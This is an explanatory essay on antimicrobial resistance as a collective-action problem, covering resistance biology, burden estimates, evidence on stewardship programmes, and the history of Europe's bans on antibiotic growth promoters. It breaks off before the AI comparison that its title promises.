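# Global governance of antimicrobial resistance and what its record predicts for restraint on AI

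## Why resistance makes antibiotic restraint a collective problem

Antimicrobial resistance (AMR) is the evolved ability of bacteria, viruses, fungi or parasites to survive drugs that once killed them or stopped their growth. Most AMR policy concerns bacteria and the antibiotics that doctors, veterinarians and farmers use against them. Antibiotics cure pneumonia and bloodstream infections and make surgery and chemotherapy safe enough to attempt. But any use of an antibiotic, even one that saves a life, can give resistant bacteria an advantage over susceptible ones, so the drugs become less effective as people use them. In *Governing the Global Antimicrobial Commons*, Hoffman, Savulescu and colleagues (2020) date the first schemes to restrain use to the 1940s. They blame the failure of past efforts partly on schemes that covered only one country or one sector, while resistance spread between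 countries and sectors.

### How resistance arises and spreads

Bacteria occasionally make errors when they copy their DNA to divide. In a population of billions, a few cells may carry a mutation that makes a particular antibiotic less effective against them, even before they are exposed to it. The mutation might alter the protein that the drug binds to, or speed up a pump that pushes the drug out of the cell. Without the drug, these cells have no advantage, and many grow slightly more slowly than their neighbours. Once a patient or an animal takes the antibiotic, the susceptible cells die and the resistant ones multiply, using the space and nutrients left behind.

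This selection also happens outside the infection being treated. An antibiotic pill taken for a chest infection passes through the gut, where it kills susceptible members of a large and mostly harmless bacterial population and spares the resistant ones. Even a correct prescription therefore promotes resistance, and an unnecessary one promotes it just as much without any benefit.

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his Nobel lecture of December 1945 that microbes readily become resistant when exposed to doses too small to kill them. He imagined a man who takes too little penicillin for a sore throat and passes the resistant bacteria to his wife, who gets pneumonia and dies because penicillin doesn't work against them.

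Bacteria can acquire resistance genes from one another, which is faster than each lineage developing resistance through its own mutations. Many bacteria carry plasmids, small rings of DNA that are separate from the chromosome and replicate on their own. In conjugation, one cell connects to another and transfers a copy of a plasmid while keeping the original. The recipient can belong to a different species, so a resistance gene that built up in harmless gut bacteria can end up in a bacterium that causes disease. Plasmids often carry several resistance genes, in which case using any one of the drugs concerned favours bacteria that resist them all.

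People carry resistant strains in the gut without symptoms when they fly abroad or enter hospitals in other countries. Animals, food and wastewater also spread them. A country that uses antibiotics sparingly still receives strains that evolved under heavy use elsewhere, and its restraint protects people abroad who contributed nothing to it.

### A common pool

Political scientists sort goods by two properties. A good is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it, and rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others. In 1977, Vincent and Elinor Ostrom combined these properties into a table of four types of goods.

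| | Rivalrous | Non-rivalrous |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private goods (a box of pills) | Club goods (a subscription service) |
| **Non-excludable** | Common-pool resources (the effectiveness of an antibiotic) | Public goods (street lighting) |

Some economists have described antibiotics as global public goods. Weldon, Liddell and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing antimicrobial resistance as a series of collective action problems*, consider this a mistake with practical consequences. With a public good such as street lighting, it is hard to get someone to pay for it, but the number of people who use it doesn't matter. With a common-pool resource, the amount of use matters as well as the supply. The pill itself is a private good, but the drug's effectiveness is a shared resource, and each course taken may reduce it for everyone. Weldon and colleagues concede that science cannot yet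 quantify this effect.

A small example shows why people overuse a shared resource like this. Suppose ten livestock producers can use the same drug. Each producer who uses it gains 3 but does 10 in harm, split equally among all ten. Using the drug therefore leaves that producer 2 better off and each of the other nine 1 worse off. If all ten use it, each gains 3 and loses 10, ending at −7, whereas each would be at zero if none had used it.

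A producer's incentive to use the drug stays the same however many others use it. If *k* others do, a producer who joins them nets 2 − *k* and one who abstains nets −*k*, so using the drug is always better by 2. The worst outcome, −9, falls on a producer who abstains while the other nine use the drug. The incentive does depend on the size of the group. With only three producers, a user would bear a third of the harm, or 3.33, and would stop out of self-interest. With four or more, the private gain exceeds the user's share of the harm. With ten producers, a charge of more than 2 on each use would reverse the incentive, provided that someone could observe the use and collect the charge.

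Real antibiotic use is harder to manage than this. The harm arrives years later, often in a hospital far from the farm or clinic that contributed to it. Much of it falls on people who had no part in the decision to use the drugs, like the wife in Fleming's story.

### Nine problems around one threat

The ten producers face what Weldon and colleagues call a commons dilemma, in which each party does best by using the resource freely, whatever the others do, but if all do so, they end up worse off than if all had held back. They prefer this term to "tragedy of the commons" because Ostrom found that many communities managed shared resources without ruining them. In their two-player version, each player gets 3 if both conserve and 1 if neither does. If only one conserves, that player gets 0 and the other gets 5.

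They argue that most writing on AMR stops there and so misses other obstacles to cooperation. They take the main tasks of AMR policy, ask what kind of good each one concerns and whether the difficulty is in providing the good or in using it, and then work out the payoffs. They identify nine problems.

| | Task | Good at stake | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conserving existing antimicrobials | Common pool (use) | Commons dilemma |
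| 2 | Developing new antimicrobials | Common pool (provision) | Volunteer's dilemma |
| 3 | Giving everyone access to antimicrobials | Common pool (provision) | Weakest link |
| 4 | Building surveillance of resistance in every country | Public good | Weakest link |
| 5 | Agreeing on common surveillance methods | Public good | Pure coordination |
| 6 | Adopting those methods where switching is costly | Public good | Stag hunt |
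| 7 | Giving everyone access to diagnostic tests and alternative treatments | Public good | Weakest link |
| 8 | Inventing better surveillance, tests and alternative treatments | Public good | Volunteer's dilemma |
| 9 | Preventing infections worldwide | Public good | Weakest link |

In a volunteer's dilemma, one or a few parties can supply a good that benefits everyone, but only they pay for it. Weldon and colleagues give the good a value of 5 to each player and a cost of 1 to the volunteer, so the volunteer ends with 4 and the bystander with 5. If each waits for the other, both get nothing. New antibiotics fit this pattern because a country that pays to develop them adds to the supply for all, and the lack of new drugs is partly a result of countries waiting for others to pay. The remedy is to share the cost, which does not require every country to take part. In that respect, the problem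 is easier than conserving existing antibiotics.

In a weakest link problem, the best result requires every party to reach a minimum level of effort, and extra effort by the strongest cannot make up for a shortfall elsewhere. Infection prevention is the clearest case. A country with excellent hospitals can still admit a patient who picked up a resistant strain abroad. Countries that fall short often lack money or laboratories, and past a certain point a rich country gains more by investing in another country's health system than by spending more on its own.

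In a stag hunt, the hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Both players get 5 if they cooperate, and a player who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. Surveillance of resistance can become this kind of problem. If any common method of recording resistance would work, countries only need to agree on one, which is pure coordination. But once some of them must pay to replace methods they already use, they may prefer the small, certain benefit of keeping those methods unless they trust the others to switch.

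An agreement has to do more in a commons dilemma than in a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, a party that is confident the others will cooperate wants to cooperate too, so assurance is enough. In a commons dilemma, that confidence makes cheating more attractive, so the agreement needs limits that someone enforces. A stag hunt and a weakest link are more alike. In the two-player payoffs that Weldon and colleagues give, the best reply in both games is to cooperate only if the other player does. Cooperation fails in a stag hunt because the parties distrust each other, and in a weakest link because a party lacks the means to cooperate.

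Only one of the nine problems is about restraint in the ordinary sense, though that count doesn't measure how much each problem matters. The scheme also assumes that parties calculate their interests, and Weldon and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out culture, norms and habit. The scheme still shows why a single remedy is unlikely to work. Hoffman and colleagues point out that the remedies can also interfere with each other. Conserving antibiotics shrinks the market for new ones, which soon stop working if they aren't conserved too.

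### Counting the deaths

Researchers count deaths from resistance in two ways. Attributable deaths are those that would have been avoided if the same infections had been treatable, while associated deaths are those that would have been avoided if the patients had not been infected at all. If a frail patient dies of a resistant infection but would have died even if it had been treatable, the death counts only as associated.

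*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) provides the most comprehensive estimates. It attributes 1.14 million deaths in 2021 to resistance (95% uncertainty interval 1.00–1.28 million) and associates 4.71 million with it (4.23–5.19 million). The larger figure includes the smaller one, but news reports sometimes treat them as separate. The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026) described the 4.7 million as "others", in addition to the million killed by resistance.

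In the scenario Naghavi and colleagues consider most likely, deaths attributable to resistance rise to 1.91 million a year by 2050. The total for 2025 to 2050 is 39.1 million, and EconoTimes' *WHO Finds AMR Plans Lag as Study Projects 39.1 Million Deaths* (2026) gives a range of 33 million to about 46 million. A review of AMR that began in 2014 forecast 10 million deaths a year by 2050. That much-quoted figure drew scientific criticism, and the newer forecast of attributable deaths is about a fifth of it.

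Death certificates rarely record resistance, so these totals come from a series of statistical models. Naghavi and colleagues first estimate how many deaths involve sepsis, the life-threatening organ failure that can follow infection. They divide those deaths among types of infection, such as pneumonia or meningitis, and then among the bacteria responsible. For each of 84 pairings of bacterium and drug, they estimate how often the bacterium resists the drug and how much resistance raises the risk of death. Multiplying these estimates gives the attributable deaths. To calculate associated deaths, they replace the added risk with the share of fatal infections that were resistant.

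The study uses 520 million records and bacterial samples, but they are unevenly spread. Its models of sepsis and infection type draw on data from only 23 countries, although the results cover 204 countries and territories, some of which supplied no data. For lack of data, the researchers also assume that resistance raises the risk of death by the same proportion everywhere and at every age. With better data and methods, the estimate of deaths attributable to resistance in 2019 fell from 1.27 million in an earlier study to 1.20 million in this one.

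Studies that follow patients suggest that resistance does not endanger everyone equally. In August 2026, Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* reported on research that tracked nearly 10,000 patients in 41 Asian hospitals for 28 days. All had caught a bloodstream infection in hospital or pneumonia while on a ventilator. Of those with resistant infections, 37.7% died, compared with 30.0% of those with susceptible ones. After adjusting for age, illness and severity, the researchers attributed 19.8% of the deaths to resistance, nearly double the 10.5% implied by earlier modelling. The added risk was greatest in lower-middle-income countries and small or absent in high-income ones.

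That would suggest that the global figures are too low, at least for infections caught in hospitals in poorer countries. But the 2026 study *Mortality and Length of Stay Associated With Community-Acquired Escherichia coli* found no higher mortality among patients with resistant infections. It covered bloodstream infections that began outside hospital in nine low- and middle-income countries. Two-thirds of its patients were under 18, and it included only hospitals with their own microbiology laboratories. Both results may be right for the patients studied, but together they suggest that the true uncertainty is wider than the published intervals.

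One in six of the laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections reported to the World Health Organization (WHO) in 2023 resisted the antibiotic used against them, according to AiSeek's *WHO warns AMR still threatens medicine* (2026). This figure excludes untested infections, and The Straits Times reported that only 36% of countries have a laboratory able to test for every bacterium and fungus that WHO monitors.

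Deaths are also a poor gauge of whether resistance is getting worse, because a country can cut its deaths from resistance while antibiotics become less effective. Associated deaths barely rose between 1990 and 2019, from 4.78 to 4.94 million. Naghavi and colleagues found that growing resistance alone would have added 675,000 deaths, and population growth and ageing about 2.5 million more. A fall in the death rate from sepsis lowered the total by 3.1 million. Much of that fall came from vaccines, clean water and sanitation, which reduced infections among young children.

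### Too little as well as too much

Many more people may die because they cannot get antibiotics than because antibiotics fail. Weldon and colleagues cite an estimate that 5.7 million people a year die of infections that existing drugs could treat. The estimate dates from 2016 and used different methods from the burden study, so the ratio of about five to one is rough, but these differences probably do not explain a gap that large. In *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance*, Hoffman, Caleo and colleagues (2015) blame markets, which undersupply people who cannot pay and oversupply wealthier people who do not bear the full cost of what they take. They noted that basic injectable antibiotics alone could prevent 244,000 newborn deaths each year. In the United States, meanwhile, about 43% of antimicrobial prescriptions at outpatient visits in 2015 were inappropriate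 or lacked a documented reason.

Wider access to antibiotics makes it harder to keep them effective, because treating more people exposes more bacteria to the drugs. But poor access also contributes to resistance when untreated infections spread, or when patients stretch a few pills over too many days or buy substandard ones.

*Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption* (Singer, Gleason and colleagues, 2026) estimates what restraint would achieve by itself. It compares resistance with antibiotic use in 114 countries from 2000 to 2018, using more than 30 million bacterial samples. For each pairing of bacterium and drug class, it estimates an elasticity, the percentage change in resistance associated with a 1% change in use. Using 10% less across all drug classes would be associated with 38,000 fewer deaths attributable to resistance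 a year, about 3% of the total, when these elasticities are applied to figures for the burden of resistance. That reduction equals 0.50% of all deaths from bacterial disease, and 0.34% in sub-Saharan Africa, where the risk of such a death is highest.

These are observational associations across countries and years, with limited data from poorer countries. The main analysis also compares resistance with antibiotic use in the same year, so it cannot measure the benefit of keeping a drug effective for decades longer, which is the strongest reason to conserve it. Still, the result suggests that lower consumption alone may not save many lives in the near term.

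Forecasts by Naghavi and colleagues support the same conclusion. Better treatment of severe infections and wider access to antibiotics could avert 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, compared with 11.1 million from a steady supply of new drugs for one hard-to-treat group of bacteria. The 92 million includes deaths from infections that are not resistant, so it doesn't measure the gain against resistance alone, but this hardly weakens the case for governments to spend on access.

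Poirier, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Social science contributions to the global action plan on antimicrobial resistance*, therefore propose a ceiling on worldwide antimicrobial use and a minimum standard of access for everyone. The cuts would have to come from use that does little or no good, which prescribers often find difficult to recognise. Singer and colleagues note that rapid tests remain limited for the fevers and coughs that account for most antibiotic consumption, and that in poorer countries the person handing out the drug may have no medical training. Without a test, someone treating a feverish child has to guess whether an antibiotic would save the child's life or be wasted.

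## Stewardship programmes in hospitals and clinics

Antimicrobial stewardship is an organised effort to give antimicrobials only to patients who need them, and to choose the right drug, dose and duration. Two American doctors, John McGowan and Dale Gerding, coined the term in 1996, but researchers had estimated as early as 1968 that half of all antimicrobial use was unnecessary or inappropriate. In hospitals, a small team led by an infection specialist and a pharmacist usually does this work. Most family doctors have no such team, although primary care accounts for around 90% of human antibiotic use (ContagionLive, 2026).

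### The main tools

Some hospitals list the antibiotics they most want to protect, and the pharmacy releases one only after an infection specialist approves the request. This prevents even the first unnecessary dose. But it requires a specialist on call at night, and a patient with sepsis can deteriorate while the doctor waits for approval.

In other hospitals, doctors prescribe freely and a pharmacist or specialist checks the decision afterwards, an approach known as audit and feedback. The reviewer reads the patient's record on the second or third day, when laboratory results have usually arrived. They may advise the doctor to stop the antibiotic, switch to one that kills fewer kinds of bacteria, or replace a drip with tablets, but the doctor can refuse. Patients don't have to wait for a drug while the prescription is reviewed, though unnecessary treatment may run for a couple of days before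 anyone questions it.

Treatment guidelines give reviewers a standard for judging prescriptions. They set out the drug, dose and number of days for each common infection, ideally adjusted for local resistance. Only 63% of countries report having guidelines on appropriate use, according to WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026), and just over half monitor national antibiotic use.

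Rapid diagnostic tests can reduce the guesswork in prescribing antibiotics. A laboratory typically needs a day or more to grow bacteria from a sample and longer to test which drugs kill them, so doctors often start with an antibiotic that covers many species. Faster tests detect bacterial DNA or measure a protein in the patient's blood that rises during bacterial infection. They reduce antibiotic use only if doctors act on the results. Even a confirmed viral infection may not change the prescription. Martínez-Suárez, Salamanca-Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness and safety of a prospective audit and feedback-based antimicrobial stewardship program*, cite figures showing that more than 70% of hospital patients with COVID-19 received antibiotics, although only 3.5% had a bacterial infection alongside the virus and 14.3% developed one later.

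WHO also groups antibiotics by how freely doctors should use them. It introduced this classification, called AWaRe, in 2017 with its list of essential medicines, according to *Surveillance of Antimicrobial Consumption* from HPSC, Ireland's disease surveillance centre. The descriptions below follow those of the research organisation One Health Trust (2026).

| Group | Intended use | Example |
|---|---|---|
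| Access | First choice for common bacterial infections | Amoxicillin |
| Watch | More cautious use, because these drugs are more likely to promote resistance | Ciprofloxacin |
| Reserve | Last resort for severe infections that resist other drugs | Colistin |

AWaRe lets governments set targets for the kind of antibiotics people take. The European Union wants at least 65% of consumption to come from the Access group by 2030, and the United Nations has set a global target of 70%. But the Access share doesn't measure total use. If a country uses six doses of Access drugs for every four of Watch drugs, its Access share is 60%. If its doctors then add four doses of amoxicillin, an Access drug, for colds, which it cannot cure, the share rises to 71% and the country meets both targets by using more antibiotics unnecessarily.

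### Prescribing less without harming patients

The main evidence on hospitals is a 2017 Cochrane review by Davey, Marwick and colleagues, *Improving how physicians working in hospital settings prescribe antibiotics*, which covers 221 studies, including 58 randomised trials. They distinguished restriction, which uses rules such as prior approval to limit what doctors can prescribe, from enablement, which gives doctors advice or feedback.

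In 29 trials with 23,394 patients, most of which tested enablement, the share of patients treated according to hospital policy rose from 43% to 58%. In 14 trials, the average antibiotic course fell by 1.95 days from 11.0 days. Restriction and enablement each improved compliance, and restriction worked better when hospitals combined it with enablement. Although 62% of the randomised trials had a high risk of bias, the main results were similar when the reviewers included only trials with a low risk. They concluded that more trials comparing stewardship with no stewardship were unlikely to change the findings.

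Shorter courses and fewer drugs could still hurt patients if doctors withhold treatment from people who need it. In 28 trials with 15,827 patients, the death rate was 11% both with and without stewardship. The 95% confidence interval, rounded to whole percentage points, runs from one fewer death per 100 patients to no difference, which makes a large increase in deaths unlikely. Patients in stewardship programmes also went home about a day earlier. The reviewers had more doubts about restriction, because one trial and six other studies raised concerns that it could delay treatment and damage trust between infection specialists and ward doctors.

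These results come mostly from rich countries, with 183 of the 221 studies done in North America or Europe. Van Dijck, Vlieghe and Cox (2018), in *Antibiotic stewardship interventions in hospitals in low-and middle-income countries*, found only 27 suitable studies and rated 24 of them at medium or high risk of bias.

*Context-specific impact of antimicrobial stewardship on antibiotic use and antibiotic resistance* (2026), a later, larger and better-controlled study, followed more than 141,000 patients in two Vietnamese hospitals. In one hospital, the share of patients who received any antibiotic fell from 68.3% to 63.9% under the programme, while it rose from 72.0% to 76.3% in a control group. In the other, it fell from 71.4% to 70.1% with the programme and from 67.0% to 66.4% without it. These percentages are not statistically adjusted, but they suggest that the success of stewardship depends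 heavily on the hospital that adopts it.

Family doctors are harder to supervise because no specialist reads their patients' records every few days. Hallsworth, Chadborn and colleagues (2016), in *Provision of social norm feedback to high prescribers of antibiotics*, tested a cheaper method on 1,581 English general practices in the top fifth of prescribers in their area. In September 2014, England's Chief Medical Officer wrote to the 3,227 general practitioners (GPs) at half of these practices, telling each GP that their practice prescribed antibiotics at a higher rate than 80% of practices nearby. The letter also suggested three ways to cut back, including delayed prescriptions, which patients use only if they don't get better.

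Over the next six months, pharmacies dispensed 126.98 antibiotic items per 1,000 people at the practices that had received letters and 131.25 at the others, after adjustment for age, sex and past prescribing. That is a reduction of 3.3%, or about 73,000 items, which is 23 per letter. The researchers then randomly reassigned the practices and gave half posters and leaflets for patients, but prescribing did not fall significantly. Public health officials went on to send letters to the highest prescribers every year, according to *Provision of social norms feedback to general practices*, a later trial.

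The letters cost so little that even a small effect made them worthwhile. But Hallsworth and colleagues measured only prescriptions and their cost, so their trial cannot show whether patients were equally safe or resistance changed.

### Whether resistance falls when use falls

Hospitals can therefore prescribe less with little apparent risk to their patients. The evidence that this reduces resistance is much weaker. Cochrane's reviewers found 11 studies that measured resistant gram-negative bacteria, a group that includes *Escherichia coli*. The median change was a 12.9% fall, but the middle half of the results ranged from a 35.3% fall to a 25.2% rise. Nine studies of resistant gram-positive bacteria, which include the hospital infection MRSA, were just as inconsistent. The reviewers concluded that the results varied too much for a reliable judgement. *Clostridium difficile* infections often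 follow antibiotic treatment because the drugs clear away competing gut bacteria. In seven studies, these infections fell by a median of 48.6%, which would directly benefit patients, though the reviewers rated the evidence as very uncertain.

Newer research has not settled the matter. A November 2026 review of stewardship for dialysis patients, *Impact of antimicrobial stewardship interventions on prescribing and patient outcomes*, found no significant effect on MRSA or on two groups of bacteria that resist carbapenems, a class of powerful hospital antibiotics. One study did find fewer infections with, and less carriage of, enterococci that resist vancomycin, another important hospital antibiotic.

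The effect of stewardship on resistance is hard to detect in a single hospital. Patients arrive carrying resistant bacteria from other hospitals, nursing homes and countries, and one hospital may find too few resistant samples to show a change. Researchers have learned more from places where a whole population cut its use of one drug.

The best-known stewardship success came in Finland, where erythromycin was losing its effect on group A streptococci, the bacteria that cause strep throat, around 1990. Finnish experts advised doctors to prescribe fewer macrolides, the class to which erythromycin belongs. Between 1991 and 1992, consumption fell from 2.40 to 1.38 defined daily doses (the standard amount an adult takes in a day) per 1,000 inhabitants per day. Helena Seppälä and colleagues reported in 1997 that the share of these streptococci resistant to erythromycin dropped from 16.5% in 1992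 to 8.6% in 1996. But the study had no control group, and strains of streptococci also displace one another for reasons unrelated to antibiotics, so lower use may not account for the whole decline.

Britain made a far deeper cut with no such result. Its doctors prescribed 97% fewer sulphonamides in 1999 than in 1991, mainly because official advice restricted a common combination pill over rare but serious side effects. Virve Enne and colleagues compared *E. coli* samples that a London hospital had collected at the start and end of this period. They found sulphonamide resistance in 39.7% of the earlier samples and 46.0% of the later ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

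Doctors in the Swedish county of Kronoberg tested whether prescribing less of an antibiotic would reduce resistance to it. They cut their use of trimethoprim, a drug for urinary infections, by 85% for two years, but resistance in *E. coli* barely changed.

### Fitness costs and linked genes

Resistance declines after a drug is withdrawn only if resistant bacteria grow more slowly than susceptible ones. Biologists call this a fitness cost. If resistant cells multiply more slowly by a fraction *s* in each generation, and their ratio to susceptible cells starts at *r*, the ratio after *n* generations is *r*(1 − *s*)ⁿ. Starting from equal numbers, a fitness cost of 5% reduces the ratio to one to twenty after about 58 generations, while a fitness cost of 0.1% takes about 3,000. At one generation a day, the decline takes about two months in the first case and eight years in the second. Any remaining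 use of the drug slows the decline or stops it.

A second mutation may also restore the growth that a resistance mutation impaired, while leaving the resistance intact. Susceptible bacteria then have no growth advantage over resistant ones. This gives hospitals a reason to restrain use early, since bacteria have had more time to adapt to a drug that has been in heavy use for decades.

Linked genes are another obstacle, because using any drug that a plasmid protects against helps preserve all the resistance genes on it. In the London samples, the genes for sulphonamide resistance were often on plasmids that also carried resistance to other drugs, which British doctors continued to use. Enne's group later found that one such plasmid even made its host bacteria grow slightly faster without any antibiotic present.

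These mechanisms help explain why results differ between drugs and bacteria. For example, resistance to colistin fell in China after the government banned the drug as a growth promoter in animal feed. The mechanisms also suggest that a hospital should restrict drugs with linked resistance together, because if it restricts only one, doctors may just switch to another that selects for the same bacteria.

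Restraint may still be useful even where it fails to reverse resistance. The British and Swedish doctors cut back on drugs to which many bacteria were already resistant, so their experience provides little evidence about how much restraint slows the spread of resistance to a newer drug. That benefit is harder to demonstrate, because no one can observe the resistance that would otherwise have emerged.

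### Falling use and rising infections in England

The United Kingdom has tried to restrain antibiotic use in people for longer than most countries. On 4 December 2026, its governments published the Department of Health and Social Care's *UK 5-year action plan for AMR* (2026), which covers the second year of the 2024 to 2029 plan. The plan calls for a 5% cut in human antibiotic use from 2019 levels and no increase in a specified set of resistant infections.

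Judging by England's figures, the target for antibiotic use was easier to meet than the target for resistant infections. National Health Service (NHS) antibiotic consumption fell by 10.7% between 2019 and 2025, from 17.8 to 15.9 defined daily doses per 1,000 inhabitants per day, according to the UK Health Security Agency's *Over 400 antibiotic-resistant infections each week in 2025* (2026). This total excludes private prescriptions, but those also fell, from 0.61 to 0.48 between 2024 and 2025, so in that year at least patients did not replace NHS antibiotics with private ones. Yet resistant bloodstream infections rose by 16.8% over the six years, from 18,086 to 21,129.

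That rise does not measure how far stewardship failed, because the number of resistant infections can grow when more people get bloodstream infections of any kind, even if the resistant share stays the same. Almost half of the 2025 cases were in people over 74, and an ageing population will produce more such cases. The increase also slowed, from 9.3% in 2024 to 3.2% in 2025. Without a comparable population that kept prescribing at the 2019 rate, nobody can tell how many infections the lower use prevented. Still, six years of falling use did not reduce the number of patients with resistant infections, and UKHSA's interim chief medical adviser, Shona Arora, said the country could not rely only on using fewer antibiotics.

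Parliament's Public Accounts Committee had been more critical in *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025). The government spent more than £560 million on its programme between 2020–21 and 2023–24, but the committee found very little progress in reducing resistant infections in people. It criticised the current plan for setting less ambitious targets than the previous one. Doctors still used diagnostic tests too little, and the poor condition of NHS buildings, which is largely outside a stewardship team's control, made cleaning and infection control harder.

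### Human consumption worldwide

Many of Britain's neighbours have not cut their antibiotic use. Consumption across the European Union averaged 20.3 DDD per 1,000 inhabitants per day in 2024, 2% more than in 2019, according to *Antimicrobial consumption in the EU/EEA (ESAC-Net)*, a report by the EU's disease control agency, ECDC. To reach its target of 15.9 by 2030, the EU would need to cut use by more than a fifth in six years. National figures ranged from 9.8 to 29.9, a threefold difference that disease alone is unlikely to explain. The Access share fell by one percentage point, to 60.3%. Giske, Högberg and colleagues (2026) used data for 2025 in *Antimicrobial consumption and resistance targets remain largely unmet 5 years before 2030* and found some progress on consumption, but not enough to put most of the targets within reach.

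People worldwide took an estimated 49.3 billion defined daily doses of antibiotics in 2023. On current trends, that would rise by 52% to 75.1 billion by 2030. Compared with that growth, a 3.3% reduction among England's highest prescribers is tiny. But part of the growth is welcome, because it comes from treating patients in poorer countries who previously went without.

In a study published in *The Lancet Public Health* in August 2026, Aislinn Cook and colleagues tried to separate excess antibiotic use from need. They sorted 186 countries and territories into four groups with similar incomes, infections and levels of resistance. In each group, they used places with low antibiotic use and few deaths from infection as benchmarks to estimate how much the others needed. Of the 67 countries and territories with data on actual use, 72% used more than the estimated optimum in 2019 and 99% used too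 many Watch antibiotics, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *A global study shows that almost all countries overuse antibiotics* (2026).

Overuse was most common in the richest group, where 33 of 38 places exceeded the optimum, compared with 15 of the other 29. But 28 of the 67 places used fewer Access antibiotics than they needed, and 36 used too few Reserve antibiotics.

The 72% depends on the choice of benchmarks. If vaccination or clean hospitals explain why a benchmark country has low use and few deaths, its neighbours could not safely copy its prescribing without copying those too. Rafael Cantón, a Spanish microbiologist who commented on the study for Science Media Centre Spain, also pointed out that many countries have very few Reserve antibiotics and that some had no data on actual use, so the researchers had to project those countries' requirements.

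The study estimates that the world needed 43.0 billion defined daily doses in 2019, with a range of 35.4 to 57.7 billion. Estimated consumption in 2023 falls inside that range. The years and methods differ, but the comparison suggests that total use may be closer to total need than the 72% implies, with too many doses going to the wrong patients or coming from the wrong group of drugs.

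## The European ban on antibiotic growth promoters

*AMR Awareness Week* (Nunan, 2026) cites an estimate that livestock farming uses about 70% of the world's antibiotics, most of them mixed into the feed or water of whole groups, often when no animal in the group has a diagnosed disease. For decades, farmers gave some of these antibiotics to healthy animals in small daily doses, only to make them grow faster. European governments took from 1969 to 2006 to end that practice, and they are still dealing with the uses that replaced it.

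### Growth promotion and the Swann report

Thomas Jukes and Robert Stokstad, at the American drug maker Lederle, discovered by accident in the late 1940s that antibiotics make farm animals grow faster. They wanted a cheap source of vitamin B12 for chicks and tried the waste left over from making the antibiotic chlortetracycline. The chicks grew faster than the vitamin could explain, because the waste still contained some of the drug. Biologists have not fully settled why this works, but the most likely explanations are that antibiotics suppress mild infections and gut bacteria that compete with the animal for nutrients. Farmers began feeding antibiotics for growth within a few years, and from 1953 British law let them buy pig and poultry feed containing penicillin or chlortetracycline without a prescription.

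In the 1960s Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, traced outbreaks of drug-resistant *Salmonella* in people to calves that dealers had moved around the country. He also showed that the bacteria could pass their resistance to other bacteria. The government appointed a committee under the biologist Michael Swann, which reported in November 1969. It proposed dividing antibiotics into two classes. Farmers could keep buying "feed" antibiotics without a prescription. These had to have little or no use in treating people or animals, and they could not cause resistance to the drugs used for treatment. All other antibiotics would need a vet's prescription. Britain followed this advice in 1971, when it began requiring prescriptions for penicillin and the tetracyclines.

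The committee accepted that growth promotion was worth money to farmers, so it tried to make the practice safer instead of ending it. This left two gaps. First, vets could still prescribe penicillin or tetracycline for a whole herd's feed to prevent disease, at doses that might also make the animals grow. Anderson's calves had received antibiotics mainly as treatment and prevention, so the committee's main restriction did not cover the use that had caused the alarm. Second, regulators had to predict which drugs would matter to medicine later. Avoparcin, which European farmers began using in the 1970s, seemed safe because no doctor prescribed it.

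### Sweden acts first

In 1986 Sweden became the first country to ban all antibiotic growth promoters. Its farmers' federation had asked for the ban because it worried that consumers were losing trust in Swedish meat. Chicken producers adapted without much trouble, but pig producers struggled at first because piglets often get diarrhoea at weaning. Martin Wierup, a Swedish veterinary scientist who reviewed the episode in 2001, found that deaths among newly weaned piglets rose by about 1.5 percentage points and that they took five or six days longer to reach 25 kilograms. For four years vets prescribed more antibiotic feed, at full treatment doses, for up to three-quarters of the pigs. Farmers then changed the feed, weaned piglets later and stopped mixing litters of different ages, and prescriptions came down. By the late 1990s total antibiotic use in Swedish animals had fallen by about 55%.

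Sweden had already banned antibiotic growth promoters on its own when it joined the European Union in 1995, but other members still allowed them. The accession terms let Sweden keep its ban until the end of 1998 and required it to make a scientific case for the ban. Sweden therefore had a strong reason to persuade the other members, since otherwise it might have had to allow the drugs again.

### Avoparcin and vancomycin-resistant enterococci

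In the late 1980s, when vancomycin was one of the last reliable drugs against several hospital infections, doctors in London and Paris reported resistance to it in enterococci, a group of gut bacteria. Avoparcin, a growth promoter, is a close chemical relative of vancomycin. Both drugs kill bacteria by attaching to the same building block of the cell wall, and a cluster of genes called *vanA* protects bacteria by changing that block so that neither drug can attach to it. Any farm that fed avoparcin to its chickens was therefore selecting for vancomycin resistance too. The strongest evidence came from Denmark.

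In 1994 Danish hospitals used about 24 kilograms of vancomycin, while Danish farms used about 24,000 kilograms of avoparcin. Frank Aarestrup, a Danish veterinary microbiologist, found resistant enterococci on conventional poultry farms but not on organic ones. Flemming Bager and colleagues then found that poultry flocks given avoparcin were 2.9 times as likely as untreated flocks to carry vancomycin-resistant *Enterococcus faecium* (95% confidence interval 1.4–5.9). The ratio for pig herds was similar, at 3.3, but chance could explain it (95% confidence interval 0.9–12.3). Denmark stopped the use of avoparcin in May 1995, Germany followed in early 1996, and the EU suspended the drug in all member states from April 1997.

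Opponents reasonably objected that the United States had never approved avoparcin, yet its hospitals had far more trouble with vancomycin-resistant enterococci than Europe's did, which pointed to heavy use of vancomycin in patients as the main cause. Later genetic work also found that the strains behind most hospital outbreaks differ from those in farm animals. There is better evidence that farm use affected how many healthy people carried the bacteria. In one German region, the share of people outside hospitals who carried them fell from 12% in 1994 to about 3% in 1997, after farms had stopped using avoparcin. Farms were probably supplying resistance genes to the general population, but nobody has worked out how many patients died as a result.

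### *Pfizer v Council* and the full ban

In December 1998 the EU's member governments, acting together as the Council, withdrew four more growth promoters: virginiamycin, bacitracin zinc, spiramycin and tylosin. All four belonged to drug classes that doctors also used or expected to need. Virginiamycin was the hardest case. It is related to a drug combination that companies were then developing against vancomycin-resistant enterococci, so resistance that developed on farms might make the new combination ineffective before it reached patients. But the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had examined the Danish evidence and concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health.

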